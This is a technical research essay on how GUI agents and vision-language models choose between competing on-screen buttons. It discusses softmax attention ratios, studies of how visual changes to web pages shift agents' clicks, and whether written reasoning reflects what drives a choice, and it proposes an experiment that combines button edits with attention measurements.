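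Average accuracy can hide most of an edit's effect. When *GUI-Perturbed* shuffled buttons and restyled pages, 14.9% of clicks switched between right and wrong. But 378 became wrong and 320 became right, so accuracy hardly changed.

### The softmax trap

If the scores of the remaining elements stay the same, deleting a rival raises their attention weights but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Suppose one head gives "Save As" a score of 2, "Save" a score of 1.5 and a blank margin a score of 0. The softmax weights are then 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If "Save" is deleted, the other two weights become 0.88 and 0.12. Before rounding, "Save As" has 7.4 times the weight of the margin in both cases, so its larger weight after the deletion is not evidence that the head compared the two buttons.

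Chen and colleagues derive the same effect for small changes. Raising a rival patch's score lowers the target's weight at a rate equal to the product of their two weights. Here the product is 0.20, so raising the score for "Save" by 0.1 lowers the weight of "Save As" by about 0.02.

When a button is deleted from a real screenshot, its visual tokens remain. They now represent empty toolbar and still get a score. If that score is 0, "Save As" has a weight of 0.79, and the empty toolbar and the margin have 0.11 each. The ratio of the "Save As" weight to the margin's is still 7.4.

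A change in the scores or the ratios would be stronger evidence, but the researcher has to compute them separately for each head, because averaging over heads can change a ratio that is constant within each one. Suppose a second head gives "Save" a score of 3 and gives "Save As" and the margin 0. Averaged over both heads, "Save As" has 5.0 times the weight of the margin before "Save" is deleted and 2.2 times afterwards.

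Even within one head, a ratio can change because the edit altered the surrounding context. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that information about the order of objects is spread over both object and background tokens. When the researchers transplanted the tokens of coloured squares and their surrounding background from another image, the model named the wrong colour. Deleting "Save" could similarly change the tokens for "Save As", which would no longer be one of two neighbouring buttons, and so its score might change without any comparison between the two.

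### Does an extra option change the odds between the others?

Click probabilities have the same problem, since they also sum to 1. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested whether adding an option changes the odds between two others. The study used text instead of screenshots to test Jev, the decision model that Bel uses to score clicks. A typical item was a customer's message to a bank, with labels for what the customer wanted. For each item, the researchers measured the odds between the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. If a model rated each label separately, those odds would stay the same.

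When two labels each had at least 5% of the probability, adding a third typically changed Jev's odds between them by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after the researchers corrected for random variation between runs. The test also distinguished two local models that choose in different ways. The odds changed by at most 3% in a model that scores each option independently, and typically by a factor of 2 to 3 in a language model that reads all the options in its prompt.

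A change in the odds still doesn't prove that a model weighs plausible rivals. An unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed Jev's odds by a factor of about 1.2. A GUI agent also receives all the buttons in one input, so even an irrelevant button might shift its odds. An experiment therefore has to compare the effect of editing "Save" with the effect of editing a button that doesn't fit the instruction.

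Adding a near-duplicate label is a more specific test. Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label. If Jev rated all three labels separately, the right label's probability should have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.64. Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it resembled, so Jev treated the two partly as one option.

Scores of 2 for the "Save As" button and 1.5 for "Save" give click probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Adding a second "Save As" button raises the combined probability of the two copies to 0.77 if the model scores each button separately, but leaves it at 0.62 if the model treats the copies as one option.

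### Changing how an item looks on a web page

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, changed the appearance of real web pages and measured which items agents clicked. The pages listed laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news articles on NPR. The agents were told to find the best item, a functional choice with no single right answer. They could scroll the page before clicking.

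On each page, the researchers altered only the item that originally came first, and kept its text the same. They made 48 versions that varied its background colour, text colour, typeface, font size, position on the page, sharpness, place in the list or card size (the card is the box that contains the item's picture and text). They ran each version 50 times with four agents: UI-TARS 7B, GLM-4.1v-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and OpenAI's computer-use agent (CUA).

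Some changes had large effects:

- Seven background colours raised the share of runs in which the agent clicked the item by 11.7 points on average.
- Enlarging the card from 0.8 to 1.2 and 1.5 times its normal size raised clicks by 12% and 20%.
- Moving the item to the end of the list cut OpenAI CUA's clicks on it from 36.4% to 0.8%, and GLM's from 28% to 3%.
- Blurring the whole card reduced clicks far more than blurring only the picture. With the strongest blur of the card, OpenAI CUA clicked the item in 2% of runs.

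Typeface and text colour had little effect on average, but the effects differed between agents. GLM clicked the item in 64% of runs when the item's text was in the Merriweather typeface, up from 28%.

Some of these effects are probably overstated because they are the most extreme results among 48 versions. Qwen's clicks fell from 32% to 6% when the picture was blurred least, but only to 10% with a stronger blur, which suggests that chance contributed. The paper's significance tests strongly support the effects of an orange background (p = 0.0008) and of last place in the list (p = 0.0003), but not that of the largest card (p = 0.08).

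The effect of placing an item last also doesn't show that the agents compared it with others and rejected it. An agent that finds a good laptop near the top may click it without scrolling to the end.

### When clicks and mentions diverge

Yu and colleagues also used another language model to judge how often an agent's written reasoning mentioned the item. They interpret mentions as a sign that the agent noticed the item or deliberated about it. Clicks and mentions often rose or fell together, as they did when the item was in a sidebar, but not always.

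| Agent | Version of the item | Clicked | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | Original | 25.6% | 55.6% |
| | In a sidebar | 6.0% | 15.5% |
| GLM-4.1v-9B | Original | 28.0% | 41.4% |
| | In the page header | 14.0% | 92.0% |
| | Green background | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| | Slightly blurred picture | 6.0% | 56.6% |

With the item in the header, GLM mentioned it in 92% of runs but clicked it in only 14%. If both rates cover the same runs, GLM mentioned the item and then chose something else in at least 78% of them. The prompt required each thought to begin with a detailed list of every visible item, so GLM may have considered the item and rejected it, or it may have mentioned the item only because the prompt required it.

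The green background produced the opposite mismatch, which is harder to explain by the prompt. GLM's clicks rose from 28% to 77%, while its mentions stayed at about 40%, so it clicked the item without mentioning it in at least 37% of runs, despite instructions to list what it saw. The judge may have missed some partial descriptions. Otherwise, the colour affected the click in a way the written reasoning didn't show. Three of GLM's five most-clicked versions had lower mention rates than the original, although Yu and colleagues conclude that frequent clicks generally go with frequent mentions.

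In experiments on photographs, too, whether a model mentions an object is a weak guide to how much that object influences its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object from each image and measures how much the answer probabilities shift. When eight models reasoned before answering, the correlation between the size of this shift and whether the reasoning mentioned the object averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. It was higher, at 0.30 and 0.26, when the models answered before explaining. Reasoning written before an answer can therefore leave out an object that affects the answer, or discuss one that hardly affects it.

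### Why a changed click doesn't reveal a process

A GUI agent's clicks depend on what else is on the screen. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that added elements resembling plausible targets drew over 15% of later clicks, while random additions drew under 1%.

But an agent can respond to a change in a rival button without comparing the buttons over time. A system can score each button separately and click the one with the highest score, as PixelOne does with patches. If a brighter background raises the score for "Save" above that of "Save As", this system will switch to "Save". A model that compares the two buttons over ten layers could make the same switch.

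The researcher can't use the click to distinguish these cases because the image is changed before the first layer runs, so "Save" could affect the click at any later point, including the final selection. To show that the model compares the buttons over time, the researcher would need evidence that both were still candidates at one stage, and that information about "Save" at that stage affected the model's later choice.

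### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have edited a rival button and measured the agent's attention before it commits to a choice. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits the content of images and modifies attention heads, but it uses questions about photographs, with no competing buttons.

*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest work on GUIs, collected the wrong clicks of ten models on five datasets and found that 74% to 88% landed on another element, compared with about 23% to 39% for random clicks. On 55% to 79% of the screens that at least two models got wrong, more than one model clicked the same wrong element. These elements would be good rivals to edit because models confuse them with the target.

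Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to give the target higher attention scores than these rivals. They used scores from the last prompt token, before the softmax, which avoids the problem described above. Before training, the scores in a sample of the model's errors did not consistently favour the target over the rival. On examples that training corrected, the scores shifted towards the target.

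That shift doesn't show how the original model chose, because the training directly rewarded the shift. Better discrimination between elements would also account for only part of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 11.3 points, from 54.7% to 66.0%, but clicks on wrong elements fell by only 3.5 points. The other 7.8 points came from fewer clicks on the background. The study included no edited screenshots, so it can't show whether changing a rival would have changed the scores or the click.

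### How to combine the edits with attention

A suitable experiment would use an open model that writes coordinates without a preceding thought, so that no written name settles the choice. It could have five steps:

1. **Build the screens.** The researcher generates toolbars from code and records the position of every button, much as Tao and colleagues did with icons on wallpaper. Each toolbar has "Save As", "Save", a weaker candidate such as "Export" and an irrelevant button such as "Print". The buttons are far enough apart that no two share a visual token.
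2. **Select close choices.** The model has to be able to click each button when the instruction names it, and to click "Save" in some of its runs on the real task.
3. **Find the commitment point.** On a separate set of screens, the researcher blocks attention to "Save" from successive layers and tokens onwards, and notes when this stops affecting the click.
4. **Edit the rival.** The researcher deletes "Save", relabels it, moves it or changes its colour or size in steps. For each version, they record the click probabilities and each head's attention scores before the commitment point, both from the instruction's words and from the last prompt token.
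5. **Change the rival partway through.** The researcher copies the vectors for "Save" from the edited run into the original one, as in activation patching, at layers before and after the commitment point.

The second step matters because models often miss all the relevant buttons. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested 19 models on screens with two designated candidates, and the click fell outside both on 60% to 92% of items. Those misses would reveal little about how a model chooses between buttons.

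The last step would give the best evidence about timing, because only copies made before the agent commits to a choice should change the click or its probability. The vectors for "Save As" are still those of the original screen when the copy is made, which also reduces the problem of altered context.

To measure the effect of a deletion, the researcher can use the odds of clicking "Save As" over "Export":

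effect = ln(odds without "Save") − ln(odds without "Print")

Suppose the model gives "Save As" a probability of 0.55, "Save" 0.30, "Export" 0.10 and "Print" 0.05. The odds of "Save As" against "Export" are then 5.5. If the model rates the buttons separately, deleting "Save" raises "Save As" to 0.79 and "Export" to 0.14, which leaves the odds at 5.5. If the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.08 instead, the odds rise to 10.6. If deleting "Print" leaves the odds unchanged, the effect of deleting "Save" is a 0.66 increase in the natural log of the odds, and a general reaction to missing buttons can't explain that increase.

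The experiment would also need controls for the effects of editing. In the photograph study, the researchers had their editing software reproduce 500 images without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, its answer still changed in 8.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% when the software removed an object. Generating the screens from code avoids most editing artefacts, but a harmless change, such as moving the whole toolbar by one pixel, would show how unstable the clicks are.

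A deleted button must also leave no trace. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes edits that remove a car but leave the red glare of its taillights. In a toolbar, a gap or leftover dividing line could reveal that a button is missing. The researcher could close the gap in one version and put an irrelevant button there in another, since either change alone affects the layout.

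Changing only the instruction keeps the image constant. Jahin and Parvez use pairs of instructions that differ in a relation, such as "left" and "right", so the correct target switches from one candidate to the other. If a model receives the screenshot before the instruction, the visual tokens are identical in both runs, so any difference in their attention scores must come from the instruction. The researcher can then check whether the heads that respond to edits of "Save" also respond when the instruction makes "Save" the better choice.
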